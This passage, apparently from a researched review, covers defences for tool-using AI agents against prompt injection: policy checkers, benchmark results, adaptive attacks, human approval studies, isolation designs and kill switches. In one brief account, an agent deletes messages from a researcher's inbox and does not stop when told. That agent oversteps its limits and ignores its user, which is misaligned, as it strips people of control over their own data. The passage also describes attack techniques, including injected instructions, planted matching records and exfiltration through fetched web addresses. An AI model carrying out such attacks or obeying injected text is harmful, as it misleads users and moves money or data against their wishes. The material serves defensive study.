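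Published examples leave similar gaps. The sample passport in Uchibeke's specification has a limit per payment and a daily cap, but the sample refund policy checks only the amount, the currency and the reason code. It doesn't require an order number, so it could not distinguish a refund on order 4471 from one on order 4472. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, lists limits on running totals and enforcement at run time as the field's two main unresolved gaps.

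### Progent's rules and updates

An administrator can write the refund rule once because the support chatbot always issues refunds under the same conditions, but a general assistant needs a different policy for each request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes that policy and ordinary code enforces it.

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The shop's rule would look roughly like this, with the host program filling in the customer's orders:

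```text
allow issue_refund when { order_id in ["4471", "4398"]
                          and amount > 0 and amount <= 50 }
```

Progent applies forbidding rules before allowing ones and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, by default it sends the model an error message with instructions to try another tool or other arguments. A rule's conditions can refer only to fixed values and the current call's arguments, so a rule cannot add up earlier refunds. To cap the total, something would have to lower the rule's limit after each refund.

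In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The model writes the first policy from this request alone, and the policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and to post. A model proposes a new policy, and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold, compares it with the old one.

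Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. If

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

the new policy $P'$ only narrows the old one, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Permission to read and post is an expansion. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, restricting posts to that name is a narrowing. One of the messages then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this misleads the model into adding permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion.

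Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. The solver cannot determine which expansions the user wants, since posting the summary and forwarding the inbox both add permissions and both were suggested by text in an email. The protection therefore depends on the approver. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that updates based on hostile tool results may also relax the constraints. It adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not block a false answer to the user.

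### PAuth's expected calls

An administrator's limit also isn't tied to what the user asked for. In an example from *Beyond OAuth*, an agent asked to pay $100 could pay $499 and stay within a $500 cap. The paper proposes PAuth, which treats the user's request as permission for exactly the calls it implies.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

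1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. The bank never runs this program. Ordinary code extracts from it the call that the bank should expect, which the paper calls a slice. Chase expects a payment to the Citi account of `balance / 4`, provided that `balance > 1000`.
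3. Citi returns a balance of $1,200 and signs it together with a record of how it arose. The paper calls this signed package an envelope.
4. Chase verifies the signature, works out that a quarter is $300 and compares this with the agent's call. It accepts $300 to Citi. If an injection has changed the amount to $301 or the recipient to someone else, Chase asks the user.

The test set, AuthBench, has 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviate from them, for example in the amount or the recipient. PAuth stopped all 634. With the tasks in their original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without questions to the user. The other 29 were vague or referred to information elsewhere, as in "you can find details in the message from Bob". With the missing details added to the request, all 100 ran. GPT-4.1 did most of the translating, and the cost to each server was between $0.002 and $0.038 per task across the four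 models tested.

The 634 calls test whether the banks detect a mismatch, but not whether an attacker can plant data that matches. In one task, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend", and the bank expects a payment to whoever sent a recent transfer of exactly that amount. If a stranger had also just sent $10, the refund could go to the stranger with every signature valid.

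PAuth also places a heavy burden on the services, because each must run a language model and read the user's task. It could not replace the shop's refund rule, because a customer's request shows what the customer wants, but the shop decides who gets a refund. *Beyond OAuth* itself recommends using both kinds of check.

### CaMeL's tracking of where data came from

CaMeL also turns the request into a program, and then runs it. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model writes the program, including every tool call, and a separate quarantined model handles untrusted text but cannot influence which steps run. Suppose Priya asks the office assistant to send her acceptance to the contact address in supplier contract C-204. The program might be:

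```python
contract = read_document("C-204")
address  = quarantined_model("Find the contact address", contract)
send_email(to=address, body="We accept the contract.")
```

The planning model finishes before anything opens contract C-204, so an instruction hidden in the contract cannot add a step that reads salary reviews. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and a fixed program would send the email to that address.

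This is why CaMeL tracks the origin of each value. The interpreter that runs the program records that `address` came from the contract, and a policy on `send_email` can block a recipient taken from a document an outsider wrote. The same policy would block the supplier's real address, because tracking shows that a value is untrusted but not whether it is correct. Priya would have to confirm the address, or the shop would have to keep a list of approved suppliers.

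Christodorescu and colleagues call this approach "solution as code" and point out that it assumes tools with clear meanings. For example, a policy can refer to the recipient of `send_email`, but it can do much less with an agent that clicks at positions on a screen.

### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks that Betser and colleagues used for AgenTRIM. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 70 tools and 27 attacker goals. Each test pairs a user task with an attacker goal and places the injected text where a stranger's text would appear, such as in an email or a file. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that fixed code then checks the state of the simulated world, such as whether money has moved, so no model has to judge the result. Researchers report how many tasks the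 agent completes, with and without attacks, and how often the attacker succeeds.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task completion roughly unchanged. Without updates to the first policy, attack success was 2.5%. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, now more than two years old, and left out two attacks that steer the agent to another legitimate hotel. For Claude Sonnet 4, attack success was only 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it.

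CaMeL's extra planning makes it more expensive to run, because model providers charge by the token, a piece of text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with the same version of GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task as an agent without a defence.

The most useful replication is in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which tested five defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The tests used 949 task-attack pairs from a later version of AgentDojo. In each run, the agent's own model also wrote whatever the defence needed.

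| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0.00% | 17,100 |

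IPIGuard has the model plan a graph of tool calls before it reads any results. DRIFT has the model write an expected sequence of calls and a checklist of arguments. CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, reads no tool results until it has fixed all calls that change something. It refuses those calls unless the user's request states every recipient, amount or other value that determines whom or what they affect.

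Progent let through more attacks and blocked more legitimate work here than it did on GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the defences to what the model writes. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model writes down what is allowed, so its mistakes can let attacks through. In CaMeL, it writes the program that does the work, and a faulty program doesn't run. On one model, Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs ended without a usable program.

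Progent was less effective with larger models in the Qwen3 family, where attack success rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger models followed injected instructions more often, and their policies did not offset this. CaMeL, by contrast, worked better with larger models in the Gemma 4 family, where the share of runs without a usable program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will lose less work as models improve at planning and writing code.

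DRIFT let through no attacks on four of the models, but on those it completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks, so the attacks had little activity to exploit. CapLite also let through no attacks, and its result is better supported because its rules exclude most of the attacker's options by design. But under attack it completed little more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. In 43% of its failures without an attack, the plan had left out a necessary change, which could not be added later because the plan is fixed in advance.

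These results don't show how the defences would perform with today's leading models, which probably write better programs and policies than GPT-4o or an 8-billion-parameter model. The tests also use a fixed set of attacks, which favours any defence that happens to detect them.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) replaces AgentDojo's fixed attacks with a search. A language model uses the record of which injections have worked so far to infer the likely type of defence and write a new injection. The system plants this injection, counts the user tasks in which the attack succeeds, and repeats the process a few times. The attacker sees only the successes, as a real attacker would when, for example, a money transfer arrives.

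Across ten defences and five models, fixed attacks often made the defences look much more effective than they were. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected text, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that model, but only Progent did the same against adapted attacks. A classifier has to recognize hostile text, which an attacker can keep rewording. Progent's enforcement compares a tool name and its arguments with a rule, so new wording helps the attacker only if it changes the policy. Shi and colleagues tested injections aimed at the policy updates, and attack success rose only marginally.

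Ma and colleagues' attacker doesn't know which defence it faces, but Xu and colleagues tested attacks tailored to a defence's design, using eight of their models. In one attack, the injected text asked the agent to fetch a web address. Progent treats this as reading and lets agents use harmless-looking reading tools freely, but an address can carry stolen text. The attack succeeded in 21 of 168 runs under Progent and none under CaMeL or CapLite, compared with 85 for the unprotected agent. In another attack, the researchers planted a record that matched the user's description of what they wanted, like the stranger's $10 payment. This worked in 32 of 104 runs under Progent and two under CaMeL. It never worked under CapLite, because CapLite accepts an identifier only if the user has stated it.

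### Common interfaces for the checks

Each agent framework has its own hooks, so a company with three frameworks may have to write its refund rule three times. Two projects, both abbreviated ACS, try to solve this. One of them, OWASP's *Agent Control Standard*, defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how policies use them, so that a company can reuse a policy across frameworks.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same aim. It defines eight points at which the host program can consult a policy: when the agent starts and stops, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the agent returns its final answer. The host program gives the policy the item under review and a snapshot of the session. The policy then allows the action, allows it with a warning, denies it or escalates it. The specification also defines what happens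 if the policy or the supporting evidence fails to load, with refusal as the safe outcome.

In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to people outside the company. A configuration file sets a policy to run before each tool call, and the policy checks the recipient's address. Python and Node programs load the same file and get the same result.

The specification carries no state from one check to the next, so any information about earlier calls that a policy uses has to be in the snapshot. The limit on total refunds will therefore work only if the host program includes the earlier refunds. If it leaves them out, all six will go through without any error.

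Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which is to adopt the specification in its next version, checks calls to MCP tools in this way. Microsoft claims that evaluating a typical set of rules takes less than a millisecond. The much longer delay in Uchibeke's figures may include a request to a separate service. Microsoft reports that a model with safety instructions but no enforcement broke policy in 26.67% of cases in a test with 45 adversarial prompts. Both of Microsoft's figures come from internal tests, and 45 prompts are too few to give a precise rate. Microsoft acknowledges that, as of April 2026, the toolkit did not yet connect individually harmless calls that may be harmful together.

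### Can anyone write the policies?

A decision point depends on a correct policy, and the main objection to all these designs is that nobody can write one for open-ended tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent's purpose changes with each request, and that the request is often incomplete.

The policy has to come from somewhere, and each source brings its own mistakes.

| Source of the policy | Blocks legitimate work when | Lets harm through when |
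|---|---|---|
| An administrator | A genuine need isn't covered by the rules | A rule lacks a condition, such as a total |
| The user's request | The request leaves a value to be found later | Planted data fits the user's description |
| A model that updates it during the task | The model leaves out a necessary tool | Hostile text leads the model to add one |

Administrators can test and correct their rules, and a rule about refunds applies however the customer phrases the request. But administrators write these rules without knowing the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that people make mistakes in such policies too, and even a small shop needed a second attempt to get its refund rule right.

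Policies derived from the request are tighter. PAuth derives them by translating the request, and CapLite by matching values in it. When these methods fail, the user typically gets an extra question, as in PAuth's 29 vague tasks. This is safe, but it brings back the interruptions that an agent was supposed to remove.

A model that updates the policy during a task can handle requests whose details emerge later, such as the tasks in Alice's email. It can also be too permissive and too strict at the same time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, while task completion in the absence of attacks fell by almost 16 percentage points.

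In the *AutoDojo* tests, Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much the user had specified. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever some text said. In that case the text is supposed to choose the action, so no rule about tool names can separate what the text's author wants from what an attacker wants. Ma and colleagues note that people typically leave details to their agents.

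The objection is weaker than it seems for the shop, because the refund rule sets out what must hold whenever money leaves the shop, regardless of what a customer asks or which tools the chatbot needs. Similar rules can be written for deleting records, changing account details or paying suppliers. But they cover only tools with a clear effect. The objection still applies to a shell tool, because a rule for it would require working out the effect of any command.

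The shop can also require a call to satisfy both the administrator's limits and the policy for the current task. Progent supports this, but if the administrator's policy explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't check the task's policy. An administrator who wants both to apply should therefore write limits as prohibitions and leave the permissions to the task's policy.

Some changes will still fall outside any policy written in advance. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of the updates were expansions that needed approval. At that rate, an office whose agents propose 500 updates a day would have to review 30 of them, and someone would have to work out whether the task or an attacker had created the need for each one.

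## Human approval, isolation and limits on damage

A person who reviews 30 requests a day needs enough information to judge each one and few enough requests to keep paying attention, so the shop has to choose carefully which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, planted text could cause it to skip asking for approval.

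Approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, expensive, public or change someone's privileges:

| Action | Who approves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Nobody | Changes nothing |
| Refund $40 within the refund rule | Nobody | Small, and the rule limits the total |
| Refund $140 | A manager | Expensive |
| Delete a customer's account | Staff | Hard to undo |
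| Email all 20,000 customers | Staff | Public, and nobody can recall the emails |
| Give the chatbot a new permission | An administrator | Every later call could use it |

The agencies would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

OWASP says the approval step can be in the backend or in the extension. In its example, an extension that posts to social media has the approval routine inside its post function, so approval is required no matter which host program calls the function. Approval in the backend also covers calls that bypass the extension.

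### What the approver has to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what the user asked for and what went into the file.

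The proposed display quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. One sentence then states the combined effect, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The facts come from a monitor that records the agent's calls, because a misled agent may describe its own actions wrongly.

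Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each display. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
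| The same facts, organized around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The advantage of the proposed display over the plain log is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

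The display also depends on the monitor, which detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer would get no useful summary of the violations it missed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends also showing whether the user could undo the action.

### Running exactly what the person approved

Suppose a manager approves a $140 refund on order 4471. If the host program then asks the model to produce the call again, the new call might be for $1,400 or a different order. The approval has to apply to one particular call:

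1. The host program stores the complete call, along with a hash of any attached file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change.
2. It builds the approval display from the stored call, without using the model's description.
3. After approval, it repeats the authorization check, because the order or the refund total may have changed while the request was waiting.
4. It runs the stored call once, within a set time. If the arguments or the file have changed, it asks again.

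Without the hash, the manager approves only a file name, and an agent could replace the contents of `report.csv` before sending it. The hash ties the approval to specific contents but doesn't show the manager what they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains.

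### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which has the largest set of figures on approval, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. This high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object on larger questions.

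Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

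Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. The fall during long sessions is consistent with fatigue, but people who click quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

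Other evidence also suggests that reviewers are overloaded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so some reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than trust. A host program that stops asking about an action after the user has approved it 20 times could therefore be relying on approvals given without careful review.

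Asking fewer questions may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

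The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group with standing rules, compared with about 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. The conditions differed in several ways, so Yan cannot isolate the effect of fewer prompts. But the result suggests that actions that should never happen need a firm prohibition, because users may approve them when asked.

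### Can a person always stay involved?

US federal officials disagreed about human involvement at a conference on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop", MeriTalk reports. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

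The time required supports Rojas. At 33 seconds a decision, the median for Hossain and colleagues' proposed display, reviewing 500 actions a day would take one person about four and a half hours, while reviewing only the 30 most serious would take less than 17 minutes. The refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment suggest that a person reviewing all 500 would probably also do it less well.

But a report after the fact comes too late to prevent a file from leaking or an account from being deleted, so Phogat has the stronger case for actions that nobody can undo. It is also unclear from his quote whether a person must approve each step or only supervise the work. An agency could satisfy both officials by requiring approval for high-impact actions and monitoring the others.

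The Five Eyes guidance similarly requires human approval before high-impact actions and suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. Approval by several agents is a weaker check if they use the same model and read the same planted text.

### Separating tasks from one another

Isolation does not rely on anyone's attention. The shop's support chatbot reads text from strangers, while its operations assistant can restart the chat service. The shop can separate them in several ways:

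- **Processes.** Each agent runs in its own process with its own conversation, so text planted in a customer's message doesn't automatically reach the operations assistant.
- **Accounts.** Each process has its own operating system account. Otherwise, the chatbot could read the other agent's files, including any stored tokens.
- **Networks.** The chatbot can connect to the order system and the courier but not to the maintenance server.
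- **Data.** The chatbot works with a database that contains orders but no staff records.

Any connection between the agents weakens this separation, since planted text can pass through it. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend strictly limiting handoffs between agents and keeping high-risk agents in separate domains. The boundary itself can also fail. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed that this can happen even with an isolated test environment.

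### AgentSandbox's short-lived agents

An assistant that remembers its user raises a further problem, because the memory and the strangers' text normally end up in the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, which divides the work between a persistent agent and short-lived task agents. In their example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris:

1. The persistent agent, which keeps the user's profile, receives the request. It has no direct contact with outside services.
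2. A data minimizer selects the personal details that the task needs.
3. A new task agent receives those details and contacts the flight and hotel services. A firewall with fixed rules checks every message in both directions.
4. A filter checks the task agent's answer before the persistent agent receives it. The task agent is then deleted.

A compromised hotel service can't get the user's social security number from the task agent, because the agent doesn't have it. The firewall should block an instruction to make a fraudulent $500 payment, because the instruction doesn't match the expected format for flight results. If an injection misleads the task agent, deleting the agent should keep the injection from affecting later tasks.

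Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and one type of injection. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with AgentSandbox.

| Type of task | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 49.3% → 5.6% | 78.5% → 67.4% | 87.5% → 87.5% |
| Slack | 74.3% → 3.8% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 95.2% → 90.5% |
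| Travel | 27.1% → 7.1% | 55.7% → 67.9% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
| Office work | 26.7% → 0.8% | 38.3% → 62.1% | 77.5% → 70.0% |

The attack success rate averaged 44.4% across the four groups without a defence and 4.3% with AgentSandbox. A much simpler defence, in which the model chooses its tools before starting, reduced the average to 8.9%. But when there was no attack, the agent completed 71.2% of tasks with that defence, compared with 82.0% with AgentSandbox.

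These results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the short-lived agents contributed. The attacks were also not adapted to the defence. The data minimizer follows a policy written as prompts, so the limits on personal data depend partly on a model. Deleting the task agent doesn't reverse its actions. For example, a banking agent has to be able to send money, and its payments stand after it is deleted.

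### IsolateGPT's separate apps

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each extension, or app, its own process, memory and model instance, whereas in an ordinary assistant one model reads the descriptions and results of every app. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses the apps and passes messages between them. Ordinary code handles these messages, so an injected instruction cannot change the rules for handling them.

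If one app needs another, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the hub asks the user for permission. The hub has already made its own plan from the user's request. If the plan doesn't include the collaboration, the permission dialog displays a warning.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the effect of isolation with two ride-hailing apps. One app's description contained an instruction to add $10 to its competitor's fares. The model followed the instruction when the apps were not isolated, but with isolation the instruction stayed within its own app, and a separate model instance compared the unaltered fares.

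Isolation can also prevent accidents. In another test, a user had told a medical app about recent heart surgery, and the unisolated assistant passed this on to a travel app when booking a flight. IsolateGPT needed the user's permission to share it.

For the main test, Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4, in which apps tried to take over other apps or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission dialog, always with a warning. An attack could then succeed only if the user gave permission. If users approve a share $c$ of those dialogs, the success rate is

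$$0.076 \times c.$$

About 4.2% of attacks would succeed at the 55% approval rate for short descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' study, and about 6.6% would succeed at the 86.4% rate among Anthropic's testers. The warnings might lower these figures, but Wu and colleagues counted the dialogs and did not test how people answered them.

IsolateGPT matched the unisolated system's scores on the benchmarks that used apps, and its overhead was under 30% for about three quarters of the queries. It does not stop an attack within a single app, so a malicious email could still make the email app misuse the mailbox. The user does have to approve irreversible actions, such as sending a message.

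### Measures that only limit the damage

OWASP lists narrower tools, smaller permissions, authorization and human approval among the measures that can prevent excessive agency. It lists logging, monitoring and rate limits separately, as options that "will not prevent" it but can reduce the damage. Spending caps, backups and revocation fit the second list too, because the agent can still take a harmful action before they help.

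Suppose a rate limit allows $r$ actions an hour, each costing $\ell$, and staff take $d$ hours to notice a problem and stop the agent. If a spending cap $B$ covers the same period, the loss is at most

$$\min(r \, d \, \ell,\; B).$$

If the shop's chatbot can issue ten $40 refunds an hour and staff need six hours to stop it, the shop could lose $2,400. A daily cap of $1,000 would stop the refunds after 25. The hourly limit and the daily cap both have to count refunds across all customers, or an attacker with many accounts could avoid them. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose and leave honest customers waiting for staff.

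Rate limits do little against one very harmful call, such as a request to delete a database. Staged changes help more. The shop can delay deletions, as Railway now does, or apply a new price to one product before changing the rest. It can't recall an email, but sending the first 100 and waiting an hour before sending the rest would limit how many customers receive a mistake.

Backups need a credential that the agent cannot reach. Otherwise, one call can delete both the data and the backups, which at first seemed to have happened at PocketOS. A separate backup program can copy the database under its own account. It should keep several versions, because if an agent corrupts records for a week, that week's copies will be corrupt too. With daily backups, the shop could still lose up to a day of orders, and no backup can reverse a leak.

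Logs help shorten $d$ if someone reads them or software raises an alert. The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. In the shop, the enforcement point can record each call with its arguments, the decision, the approver and the result. The agencies acknowledge that agents produce long, repetitive logs that make useful signals hard to find. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

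Staff who notice a problem need a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told the October conference that employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch".

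For the shop's chatbot, that switch must make the host program refuse all new calls and cancel queued jobs and sub-agents. It must also make the services revoke the chatbot's access and refresh tokens, in case someone has copied them. Staff then replace any other passwords or keys that the chatbot could have read. Another reason to keep token lifetimes short is that some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked access token may keep working until it expires.

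Software can also restrict an agent before anyone notices a problem. The Five Eyes agencies recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Such triggers can cut $d$ from hours to seconds, but they respond only to behaviour defined in advance, so an agent that issues 25 ordinary-looking refunds may not set one off.
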